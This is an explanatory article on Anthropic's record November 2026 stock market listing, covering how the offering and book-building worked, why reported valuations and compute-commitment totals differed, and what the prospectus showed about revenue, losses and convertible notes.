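# Anthropic's stock market listing of November 2026 and the rise and fall of its shares

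## What did Anthropic do in November 2026, and how does a stock market listing work?

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude artificial intelligence (AI) models, first sold shares to the public on 18 November 2026, at $83 each. A company's first sale of shares to the public is called an initial public offering (IPO), and this one was the largest on record. It raised $93.5 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026), compared with $85.7 billion for Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in June. Trading began on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November, and the shares closed that day at $97.17, up 17% from the sale price. The next day they fell as low as $83.05, according to Phillips's *Anthropic Stock Came Within 5 Cents of Its $83 IPO Price* (2026), before recovering to close at $88.91 (an early figure of $88.30 also circulated).

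Anthropic is based in San Francisco. Of its seven co-founders, Dario Amodei is chief executive and his sister Daniela Amodei is president. The company trains large language models, programs that write text and computer code and can carry out long tasks on a computer, and charges businesses and individuals to use them. Its products include Claude Code, for programmers, and Cowork, for other office work. Customers can also use the models through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic reported on its web page for prospective shareholders that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. Legally, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), which must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Its purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term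 benefit.

### Why a company with $131 billion in hand sold shares

Anthropic had raised $141 billion over its life and still had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's disclosure document by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). The case for raising more was that Anthropic had signed contracts to pay far more than this for data-centre capacity and chips in future years. These compute commitments came to $895.4 billion in the amended filing that Rijo (2026) described in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, so the cash on hand would cover about 15% of them.

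Much of this spending is hard to avoid. Almazora (2026) reported in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* that an earlier draft of the filing put the commitments at $518 billion, and that Anthropic owed about 80% of that sum however little capacity it used. The company was also moving from renting everything through cloud providers to leasing dedicated data centres and chips directly. The payments fall over roughly a decade, and Anthropic expects its revenue to grow, so it did not need to hold the whole amount in advance. But its bills were largely fixed and its income was uncertain, so it had good reason to build a large reserve while investors were willing to fund one.

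Timing may have mattered too. In June, technology analysts at Constellation Research argued in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO* that there was "only so much capital to go around". They expected three companies to list at more than $1 trillion each (SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT) and thought the third to list would find it hardest to raise money. This is an outside analyst's inference about Anthropic's motive. Anthropic did avoid going third, as SpaceX listed in June and OpenAI has indicated that it may list in 2027.

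Existing holders supplied only about 2% of the shares on sale, so the offering had little to do with letting early backers cash out, which is the main reason some companies list. The listing does give existing holders a market in which to sell later, as it does the employees whom Anthropic pays partly in stock.

### From private money to a public filing

Private investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 (Quartz, 2026). On 28 May the company announced that its latest private funding round, Series H, had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The valuation was "post-money", meaning that it included the new cash, so the investors received a little under 7% of the company. Cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of the money, including $5 billion from Amazon. Anthropic also disclosed that its run-rate revenue, the latest pace of sales projected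 over a full year, had passed $47 billion.

Four days later, on 1 June, Anthropic submitted a draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. A prospectus is the disclosure document that a company must file before an IPO, and most American companies file it on Form S-1. The rules allow a company to submit the draft confidentially, so that SEC staff can question the accounts before competitors see them. Anthropic (2026) said the submission gave it "the option to go public" and that an offering would depend on market conditions.

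The draft stayed confidential until late September, when the news agency Reuters reviewed it and published figures from it. Almazora wrote that, at that point, a listing looked likely after the November midterm elections and could value Anthropic at more than $2 trillion.

### How the offering worked, step by step

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out the accounts, the risks and the company's unusual ownership structure. It leaves the price and the number of shares blank, as is normal at this stage. A company that first files confidentially must make its filing public at least 15 days before it starts to market the shares, and Anthropic waited exactly 15 days.

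On 10 November the company's executives began the roadshow, a sales tour for investors. That morning, Anthropic (2026) announced an offering of 825 million shares at between $70 and $78 each. The underwriters, a group of 22 banks led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, collected orders, helped set the offer price and sold the shares. In a typical American IPO, underwriters buy the shares from the company at a small discount and immediately resell them at the offer price, keeping the difference as their fee.

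**Order book.** During the roadshow, investors tell the banks how many shares they want and at what price. The banks record these orders in an order book, which shows how demand changes with price. The orders are not yet binding, because a company may not accept an offer to buy until its registration with the SEC takes effect.

The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November. This step is often called SEC approval, though the SEC reviews only the company's disclosure and does not judge whether the shares are worth buying. The cover of the S-1 carries a standard warning to that effect. The same day, Anthropic and its banks set the price at $83 a share, above the top of the range, and enlarged the offering to 980 million shares. Anthropic sold 956.4 million and existing holders sold the other 23.6 million, according to Anthropic (2026). Everyone who was allotted shares by the banks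 paid $83, the offer price.

Nasdaq opens trading in a new stock with an auction. It gathers orders to buy and sell, then sets the opening price at the level that matches the most shares. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 shortly before noon on 19 November and touched $114.99 soon afterwards, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic still received only $83 a share, less the banks' fee, because buyers pay other investors once trading starts.

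The offering closed on Friday 20 November, when money and shares changed hands. By then the underwriting banks had used their greenshoe, or over-allotment option, which is the right to buy extra shares from the company at the offer price. In an offering with a greenshoe, the banks sell up to 15% more shares than the basic offering contains, so they owe investors shares they do not yet have. If the price stays above the offer price, the banks buy the missing shares from the company. If it drops below, they buy them in the market, which helps to hold the price up. Anthropic's greenshoe covered 147 million shares, 15% of the 980 million in the basic offering, and the banks bought all of them from the company.

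In a separate deal that closed at the same time, seven technology companies bought 313 million non-voting shares at $83 each. This was a private placement, a sale of shares to chosen investors outside the public offering. The buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Several of them also supply Anthropic with chips or data-centre capacity.

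News reports gave different totals because they counted different combinations of these layers. The basic offering of 980 million shares came to $81.3 billion, the figure in most of Thursday's coverage. The greenshoe raised it to 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion. With the private placement, the total was $119.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026), and about $117.6 billion of that went to the company, before fees. Even without the private placement, the IPO was the largest on record, whether measured before or after the greenshoe. SpaceX raised $75 billion before its own greenshoe and $85.7 billion after it, and the next largest IPO, by the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix in July, raised $26.5 billion.

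### Why reports disagreed about what Anthropic is worth

Published valuations differed much more than published totals, even before any shares had traded. When Anthropic set its range of $70 to $78 a share, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) put the maximum valuation at $1.4 trillion, while the data company Dealroom put it at $1.02 trillion. Both used the top price of $78 but counted different shares.

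Market capitalisation is the share price times the number of shares outstanding, meaning those that somebody already owns. Fully diluted valuation is the share price times the number of shares that would exist if every option, award and convertible security became stock. Established companies usually have few such claims relative to their size, so the two figures are close and people quote the first. A young technology company that has paid its staff in stock for years can have many. On Friday, with the price at $87.28, Reuters put Anthropic's market capitalisation at $1.2 trillion and its fully diluted valuation at $1.6 trillion. Dividing by the price gives about 13.7 billion shares outstanding and 18.3 billion fully diluted.

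Anthropic's own count, in its amended prospectus of 10 November, was 13,086,672,593 shares outstanding after the offering, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026), a blog post that quotes the filing's summary of the offering. Anthropic then sold 155 million more shares than planned, plus the 147 million of the greenshoe, which brings the count to about 13.4 billion. It is unclear whether the prospectus number included the private placement. If it didn't, the total is 13.7 billion. Either total is consistent with Reuters' rounded figure of $1.2 trillion.

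The diluted count is harder to reproduce. Bot Mutiny lists about 2.85 billion more shares that employees and others could receive through options and stock awards. Adding them gives between 16.2 and 16.6 billion, well short of 18.3 billion. Rounding explains a little of the difference. The Associated Press figures in The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) value the company at $2.01 trillion at the opening price and $1.75 trillion at Thursday's close, and both imply almost exactly 18.0 billion shares. Reuters' $1.6 trillion is also compatible with that count. So the press seems to have used one diluted count of about 18 billion, some 1.5 billion or more above what the quoted options and awards explain. Shares that Anthropic has set aside for future employee grants, or securities that convert into stock, could account for the rest, but neither news agency gave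 a breakdown.

The table applies both counts to the four prices that matter most.

| Share price | Market capitalisation (13.4 to 13.7 billion shares) | Fully diluted valuation (about 18.0 billion shares) |
|---|---|---|
| $83.00, offer price | $1.11 to $1.14 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| $111.50, first trade | $1.49 to $1.53 trillion | $2.01 trillion |
| $97.17, Thursday's close | $1.30 to $1.33 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
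| $88.91, Friday's close | $1.19 to $1.22 trillion | $1.60 trillion |

A headline of "$1.5 trillion" could therefore refer to the diluted share count at the offer price, or to only the outstanding shares at the price of the first trade, which was a third higher. The choice of count also affects how much Anthropic's value seems to have risen since May. Private funding rounds normally quote a diluted figure, so the $965 billion of the Series H should be compared with the $1.49 trillion, a rise of a little over half in less than six months. About $118 billion of that rise is new cash. Comparing the $965 billion with the market capitalisation at the offer price gives a rise of only 15% to 18%, which understates the change.

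Most of these shares cannot be traded yet. The free float, meaning the shares that can be traded now, was at first roughly the 1.127 billion that Anthropic and the selling holders had sold in the IPO, or about 8% of the shares outstanding. Existing holders in an IPO normally sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time, and the law also restricts the resale of privately placed shares for a while. At Friday's close the float was worth about $100 billion, and everyone valued the other 92% of the shares at the price set by trading in the float.

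## What did the prospectus show about Anthropic's business?

The prospectus gave outside investors their first detailed look at Anthropic's accounts. The company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but most of that came from an accounting rule about loans that can turn into shares, and that part cost the company no cash. Its operating loss was only $693 million, and its operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash. The business itself was growing extremely fast and roughly covering its running costs.

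Anthropic revised the prospectus several times before the sale. The version of 26 October contained accounts to the end of June. An amendment on 2 November added the third quarter and a warning that AI might soon speed up the company's research enough to cross a threshold in its safety policy. Another amendment, on 10 November, raised the total for compute commitments. Many of the conflicting numbers in the press come from reporters using different versions.

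### Revenue, profit and cash

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times the $1.16 billion of the same period in 2025, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Costs grew more slowly than revenue, so the operating loss narrowed from $2.1 billion to $693 million, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). An operating loss is the amount by which the costs of running the business exceed revenue, before interest, tax and changes in the value of the company's debts.

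Anthropic also published an adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion, or 10% of revenue. This figure excludes pay in shares, non-cash charitable donations and settlement costs, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026). Excluding pay in shares makes the business look somewhat better than it is, because employees would otherwise want more cash, and every new share reduces existing holders' stake in the company.

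Operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash, after using $1.5 billion a year earlier. Cash flow looked better than profit partly because pay in shares counts as a cost but uses no cash. Capital spending, which covers long-lasting equipment and buildings, was only $482 million, leaving about $3.45 billion. It was low because Anthropic rented most of its computing capacity, and rent counts as an operating expense. Tully pointed out that this is changing, as Anthropic has begun to pay for chips and equipment in data centres that other companies operate. Its low capital spending in early 2026 is therefore a poor guide to later years.

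### The third quarter

Before the first amendment to the prospectus, the only third-quarter figures came from Bloomberg, which put revenue at $16.8 billion and the adjusted operating margin at 11%. Mowshowitz used these in his reading of the October filing. The amended prospectus gave higher figures for both, with revenue of $16.956 billion, according to Rijo, and an adjusted margin of 15%, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026).

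The first-quarter amounts in the table are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter amounts, so the compute figure in particular is approximate.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure cost | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |
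| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |
| Revenue per dollar of compute | $1.40 | $2.08 | $1.72 |

Revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and by 47% in the third. Percentage growth normally falls as a company gets bigger, but Anthropic's growth also slowed in dollars, from $6.8 billion of added quarterly revenue in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third. Lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52%, so they explain only a small part of the slowdown. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had struggled against its rivals because users disliked several versions of its Claude Opus model and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

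Anthropic attributed its return to an operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of spending on compute under short-term contracts, which cost much more than multi-year ones, and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion for the quarter. The short-term compute spending, equal to about half of the quarter's compute bill, matters more for the future, but Anthropic did not disclose how much it would have saved by securing the same capacity in advance.

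### Who the customers are

The number of Anthropic customers at the $100,000 level grew from 950 in September 2025 to more than 11,900 a year later. Rijo reported that more than 1,900 of these had spent over $1 million and about 250 had spent over $10 million. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that a group of existing customers was spending about nine times as much as the same group had a year earlier. Investors in software companies usually regard 120% as strong.

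Much of this growth could reverse quickly. In the first nine months of 2026, customers who pay by usage brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of revenue, while subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Kahn stressed in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers had committed by contract to about $10.8 billion of future revenue, less than Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter alone. The company has been trying to change this by offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum.

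The customer base is also fairly concentrated. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months, or roughly $8.3 billion. Nearly half of revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also sell competing AI products. Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of this year's revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. It would lose some of that revenue by enforcing those policies properly.

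### How a rising valuation produced an $80.7 billion loss

A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares under set conditions. If the notes can be exchanged for a fixed number of shares, they become more valuable as the company does. Anthropic records its notes at fair value, an estimate of what they are worth today. When that value rises, Anthropic reports a larger debt and records the increase as a loss.

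Suppose a start-up's shares are worth $10 each. An investor lends it $100 and receives the right to take 10 new shares instead of repayment. Those shares are worth $100, so the company records a debt of $100. A year later, the business has done well and each share is worth $50, which makes the investor's right worth $500. The company raises the debt to $500 and books a loss of $400, even though it has paid no money out and its business is worth more than before.

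When the investor converts, the company issues 10 shares and the $500 debt disappears. Shareholders' equity, which is what the company owns minus what it owes, rises by $500. The earlier loss had reduced equity by $400, so equity has risen by $100 over the whole period, which equals the cash the investor put in. Conversion itself causes no further loss. The other shareholders bear the real loss, because they now own 90% of the company instead of all of it. If the share price had dropped before conversion, the company would have reported a gain.

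Anthropic's case works the same way with much larger numbers. Amazon held all the notes outstanding at the end of September, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Amazon had originally lent $6.2 billion, and the notes convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares, or about $3.37 a share. Anthropic then valued the notes at $130.5 billion at the end of September, which is 21 times the sum borrowed, or $70.91 a share.

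In the first half of the year, the rise in the value of the notes accounted for $72.4 billion of the $80.7 billion net loss. The operating loss was $0.7 billion, and other non-operating items made up the remaining $7.7 billion or so. In the third quarter Anthropic lost another $23.3 billion, of which $21.9 billion came from revaluing notes and similar instruments. This brought the nine-month loss to $104 billion, which is why press reports gave a figure above $100 billion. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026), for example, attributed $94 billion of the loss to the accounting charge. The nine-month total includes the $80.7 billion first-half loss already reported in the October filing.

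Mowshowitz dismissed the loss because he considered the notes already converted in practice. That is a reasonable way to think about the economics, but most of the notes have not converted. Amazon has agreed to cap its ownership at 12% and chose not to waive the cap, so notes for only 293 million shares converted at the IPO, as Cape Fear Advisors reported in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (2026) from the final prospectus. The notes for the other 1.55 billion shares convert at the end of each quarter, as room opens under the cap. Any that never convert must be repaid.

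These shares also explain why the options and stock awards quoted earlier left the press's diluted share count about 1.5 billion short of 18 billion. Cape Fear Advisors added up every share in the final prospectus that Anthropic might have to issue, including Amazon's 1.55 billion, and got 18.14 billion.

Until the notes convert, Anthropic's reported results will worsen when its share price rises. Each $1 rise adds roughly $1.5 billion to the debt and to the reported loss, and each $1 fall reduces both by the same amount. If the shares were at $88.91 at the end of December, their closing price on the second day of trading, the remaining notes would add a loss of about $28 billion in the fourth quarter.

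Listing the shares should make the valuation less arbitrary. At the end of September, Amazon valued the same notes at $146.2 billion, $15.7 billion more than Anthropic did. Some difference is normal, because a borrower factors its own credit risk into the value of its debts, but Cape Fear Advisors found no explanation for a gap this large. At the offer price of $83, the shares behind the notes were worth $152.8 billion, more than either company's estimate.

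### What compute efficiency measures

Compute is Anthropic's largest expense, and the company told investors that it was focused on improving its compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by the cost of compute and infrastructure. In the second quarter of 2026, this ratio was 2.08, with revenue of $11.6 billion and a compute cost of $5.6 billion. It was about 0.5 in the first half of 2025, when Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

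Anthropic attributed the improvement to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had already committed to. Those commitments would work against it if revenue fell. With the third quarter's compute bill fixed at $9.86 billion, a 20% drop in revenue would cut the ratio of revenue to compute cost from 1.72 to about 1.38. The ratio had already fallen from 2.08 to 1.72 in the third quarter, because the compute bill rose by 77% while revenue rose by almost half.

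Anthropic can lose money even when the ratio is above 1, because the ratio leaves out every cost other than compute, such as salaries and marketing. In the third quarter, the company spent about 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute and about 45 cents on other operating costs, which resulted in an operating loss. The ratio also combines computing for paying customers, which has to grow with sales, and computing for research and training new models. Anthropic could cut research and training for a while to improve the ratio, at the risk of falling behind its competitors later.

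The ratio also covers only compute that Anthropic has already used. In the twelve months from October 2026, $70.7 billion of commitments fall due, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If revenue stayed at the third quarter's level, it would total $67.8 billion over that period. If compute costs equaled the payments due, the ratio would then drop to just under 1, and Anthropic would need about $122 billion of revenue to keep it at 1.72. This is only a rough guide, because payments do not exactly match accounting costs, but it shows how much growth Anthropic is already counting on in these contracts.

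### What Anthropic owes, and to whom

The largest contracts that Anthropic disclosed are with the three big cloud companies, SpaceX and the chip company Broadcom. Some are much easier for Anthropic to exit than others. The table draws on Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and on Zinner and Cape Fear Advisors.

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
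|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $47.2 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Only for a breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
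| Broadcom (chip lease) | About $125.2 billion in rent | Five years | No exit right reported |

Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft set minimums that it owes "regardless of actual usage". If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. Sean, using a slightly lower figure for Microsoft, calculates that the three minimums come to roughly $34 billion a year if spread evenly over their terms. That is about half of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

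The SpaceX deal is nominally almost as large as the Google one but far less binding. Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, the deal will cost about $3.1 billion a month. Three months at that rate would cost almost as much as all of Anthropic's compute did in the third quarter. But either company could give notice in early 2027, so Anthropic might never pay most of the $120.5 billion, and it cannot rely on keeping the capacity.

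The Broadcom lease is part of Anthropic Direct, the company's move towards leasing dedicated capacity. Anthropic's partners find the land and power and run the buildings. Anthropic hopes this will be cheaper in the long run and make it less dependent on companies that need the same capacity for their own AI products, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

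Smaller suppliers and data-centre leases make up much of the rest. Anthropic's prospectus does not name one of these suppliers, the internet infrastructure company Akamai, and Cape Fear Advisors found it only by reading the suppliers' own filings. Akamai disclosed that Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to it over seven years.

### Why the published totals range from $518 billion to $900 billion

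The October filing left the contract total blank, so reporters and analysts added up the contracts themselves, but they did not all include the same ones. Anthropic did not fill in the official total until November.

| Published total | Version | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | September draft | Anthropic's commitments at the time of the draft |
| $542 to $567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion of contracts, plus an estimate for future capacity on Google's chips (Forlini) |
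| $630 billion | 26 October | Seven computing-service and equipment-lease contracts (Tully) |
| Up to $750 billion | 26 October | At least $475 billion of cloud contracts, plus deals to lease chips (Kahn) |
| About $800 billion | 26 October | A rounded overall total (Mowshowitz) |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Anthropic's own total for purchases and leases |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | The same total, updated |

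Some of these totals can be rebuilt from the contracts. The October figures for Google ($114.5 billion), Amazon, Microsoft ($44.9 billion) and SpaceX add up to $389.9 billion, and Kahn reached $475 billion by including smaller data-centre companies such as Nscale and Lambda. Adding the $125.2 billion Broadcom lease and $150 billion for Google's chips to Kahn's figure gives almost exactly $750 billion. The same four suppliers and the lease would account for $515 billion of Tully's $630 billion, leaving $115 billion for everything else on that list.

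Much of the confusion comes from the estimate for Google's chips. Anthropic has agreed to buy more capacity on these chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031, and in October it expected to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for it. Anthropic leaves this estimate out of its official total because the final sum depends on prices and on how much capacity arrives, but Forlini included it. By November, Anthropic estimated that all its compute arrangements without a fixed price would come to $150 billion to $175 billion. Adding this brings the commitments to between $1.05 trillion and $1.08 trillion.

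Without the chip estimate, the $750 billion total falls to about $600 billion, so the rise to the $895.4 billion Anthropic reported a week later was roughly $295 billion, not $145 billion. Anthropic's total includes leases that had not started and agreements signed after 30 September. Google's minimum alone rose by almost $7 billion between the two versions.

### How much Anthropic must pay whatever happens

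About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion comes with a right to terminate or with conditions that must be met before the deal begins. According to 吕, the conditions include suppliers raising the money to build, finishing their facilities and getting regulatory approval. That leaves about $682 billion, or 76%, without either. Estimates from earlier versions put this share at 80% of the $518 billion in the September draft and 70% of the $630 billion that Tully counted.

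The $682 billion is an upper estimate of what Anthropic must pay even if it needs less compute. The clearest part is the $278.5 billion of minimum spending with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Other long-term contracts also require payment for unused capacity, but Anthropic did not give their total separately. Suppliers must also deliver the capacity, and if a data centre is late, its owner may have to wait for payment and Anthropic may be short of capacity.

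Several suppliers have agreed to help finance these bills. Broadcom will provide up to $42 billion to cover rent on the chips it leases to Anthropic, about a third of the total rent. According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), the loans carry 9% interest, which accumulates instead of being paid in cash. If the interest compounds yearly, Anthropic would owe $1.54 billion after five years for each $1 billion of rent it postponed.

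Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more as Anthropic reaches milestones for using its capacity. Google offered up to $20 billion, but this falls by up to $10 billion because Google bought shares alongside the IPO. Zinner noted that Google can also hold back some of the money if Anthropic misses its revenue targets. Anthropic could therefore find this money hardest to get when sales disappoint and it needs the money most.

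Dario Amodei defended the general approach in December 2025, arguing that Anthropic has to order capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring. The company loses customers to competitors if it orders too little, and may be unable to pay if it orders too much. He said that Anthropic plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat about nine times out of ten. The costly short-term compute purchases of the third quarter suggest that caution can also be expensive, because Anthropic had to buy at short notice what it had not reserved.

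Anthropic is in little danger of running out of money soon. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the offering and private placement brought in about $118 billion more. The total is about three and a half times the $70.7 billion in commitments due in the first twelve months. Later commitments will be harder to meet. Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to come due before the end of 2030, and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045. After the first twelve months, payments through 2030 average about $117 billion a year, compared with annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion.

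## How was the price of $83 set, and who got the shares?

Anthropic and its banks chose the price of $83 after a week of collecting orders from investors, a method known as book-building. According to *Anthropic's IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders* (Ehsan, 2026), investors ordered nearly $500 billion of shares. That was about six times the value of the 980 million shares in the basic offering. Most of those shares went to institutions such as investment funds, and about 15% reportedly to individuals. Seven technology companies, most of them Anthropic's suppliers, bought another $26 billion of stock at the same price.

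### How book-building works

Most American companies going public sell their shares through book-building, which lets the company and its banks choose both the price and the buyers. An auction would instead set the highest price at which all the shares would sell. In book-building, the banks first suggest a price range after comparing the company with similar ones and sounding out large investors. As orders come in during the roadshow, the company can change the range or the number of shares on sale.

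Suppose a company offers 100 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Investors want 600 million shares at $78, 400 million at $83 and 100 million at $100. An auction would set the price at $100. The banks might recommend $83, which would raise $1.7 billion less for the company. One reason is that at $100 every willing buyer would already have all the shares they wanted, so the price could drop as soon as somebody decided to sell. Another, which benefits the banks at least as much as the company, is that funds are more likely to buy in later offerings if they made money on the last one.

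At $83, investors in this example want four times as many shares as are on offer. The banks and the company decide who gets them, and they don't have to give every investor the same fraction of its order.

### From $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion

Over the summer, investors expected Anthropic to list at about $2 trillion, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026). In October, *Anthropic’s $2trn IPO puts AI’s circular money machine on trial* (Gibson, 2026) still gave $2 trillion as the upper end. With about 18 billion fully diluted shares, a $2 trillion valuation would have meant around $111 a share. The range of $70 to $78 a share that Anthropic announced on 10 November valued the company at between $1.26 trillion and $1.4 trillion.

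Falling share prices explain part of the difference. By the day Anthropic set its price, the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on Nasdaq, had fallen 13% from its early October peak. But the top of Anthropic's range was 30% below $2 trillion, so the market is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some companies start with a low range because they expect strong demand to push up the final price and help the shares on their first day, according to *Anthropic's IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Anthropic's bankers may well have done this. The day the company announced its range, the Financial Times reported that they were preparing to raise the valuation to $1.5 trillion or more, as Dina (2026) noted in *Anthropic IPO*.

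That day Anthropic also reported that its run-rate revenue had reached $81 billion at the end of October, up $10 billion in a month. The company calculates this figure by projecting the latest 28 days of usage fees and a single month of subscription fees over a year. Investors still questioned whether Anthropic could keep its lead, meet its revenue forecasts and pay for its computing.

Investors had ordered about twice the shares on offer by the end of the first day and six times by Thursday 12 November, according to Reuters. By Sunday, orders were close to seven times the shares on offer, according to Bloomberg's sources. Dina (2026) collected these reports in *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX’s pace*. Before the banks stopped taking orders at 4 p.m. on Tuesday 17 November, Anthropic told investors to expect a price at or above the top of the range, according to 24/7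 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO Draws $10 Billion-Plus Orders, Pricing at Top of Range* (2026).

The final price of $83 was 6% above the top of the range and 12% above its midpoint of $74. It valued Anthropic at about $1.49 trillion fully diluted. Cape Fear Advisors reported that Anthropic's final prospectus listed 13.37 billion outstanding shares, including the greenshoe and the private placement. At $83 a share, that gives a market capitalisation of $1.11 trillion, the lower of the two estimates given earlier.

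Anthropic used the demand mainly to sell more shares. At the top of the original price range, 825 million shares would have raised $64.4 billion, but the basic offering raised $81.3 billion. Of the $17 billion difference, $12.9 billion came from the extra 155 million shares and $4.1 billion from the higher price.

The extra shares also made Anthropic's listing the largest ever by money raised. Even at $83, the original 825 million shares would have raised $68.5 billion, less than the $75 billion of SpaceX's basic offering. Reports before the pricing that Anthropic would set the record had counted the private placement, which the public could not buy. Without the placement, Anthropic still raised $6.3 billion more than SpaceX, before the greenshoes. SpaceX had the higher valuation, at $1.77 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

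### How much demand was there really?

The reports of "six times" and "seven times" can both be right. At $83 a share, $500 billion of orders is about 6 billion shares, which is 7.3 times the 825 million that Anthropic first offered and 6.1 times the 980 million it sold.

Neither figure measures how many shares investors wanted to own because, as Ehsan pointed out, the orders were non-binding and padded. A fund that wants $100 million of shares and expects to get a seventh of its order has a reason to ask for $700 million. If every fund did this, the banks would have orders for seven times the shares on sale, even though the funds wanted only the number available. Each report of heavy orders also encourages other funds to ask for more, so part of the rise from two to seven times may reflect investors reacting to the earlier figures.

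Anonymous sources gave reporters these numbers, and some may have had an interest in making the deal look popular. One told Bloomberg that demand was much stronger than it had been for SpaceX at the same stage. That person thought the only comparable deal was the 2020 listing of the data company Snowflake. Snowflake's shares rose 112% on their first day and Anthropic's rose 17%, so the order book was a poor guide to how the shares would trade.

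Still, demand was strong enough for Anthropic to sell almost a fifth more shares than it had planned, at a price above its range, in a falling market. But it could have sold them at a much higher price only if many of the investors who placed orders had been willing to pay well above $83, and the order totals reported in the press aren't broken down by price.

### Which institutions got shares

Several investors placed orders of $10 billion or more, 24/7 Wall St. reported. Filling a single $10 billion order would have taken 12% of the basic offering. Such large orders, known as anchor orders, give the banks confidence early in the roadshow but leave fewer shares for other investors.

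Bankers told prospective investors that Anthropic would give priority to its existing backers and that some buyers would receive fewer shares than they expected, according to The Straits Times. A company may prefer investors who already know the business because it thinks they will hold their shares for longer. It can't be sure they will, since buyers in a public offering can normally sell on the first day.

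According to the Bloomberg reporting that Dina described, the banks turned away orders from institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong, partly because of American rules on trade in defence technology. Some of those investors looked for other ways to buy shares, including through a trust in the British Virgin Islands.

Before the shares began to trade, some investors offered to resell part of their expected allocation for a fee, which would also reduce their risk. Dina reported that the brokerage JonesTrading marketed a block of up to $500 million at 3% to 5% over the IPO price. At $83, a buyer would have paid about $85.50 to $87 a share. Anthropic warned that it does not recognise transfers it has not approved, so these buyers risked never receiving their shares.

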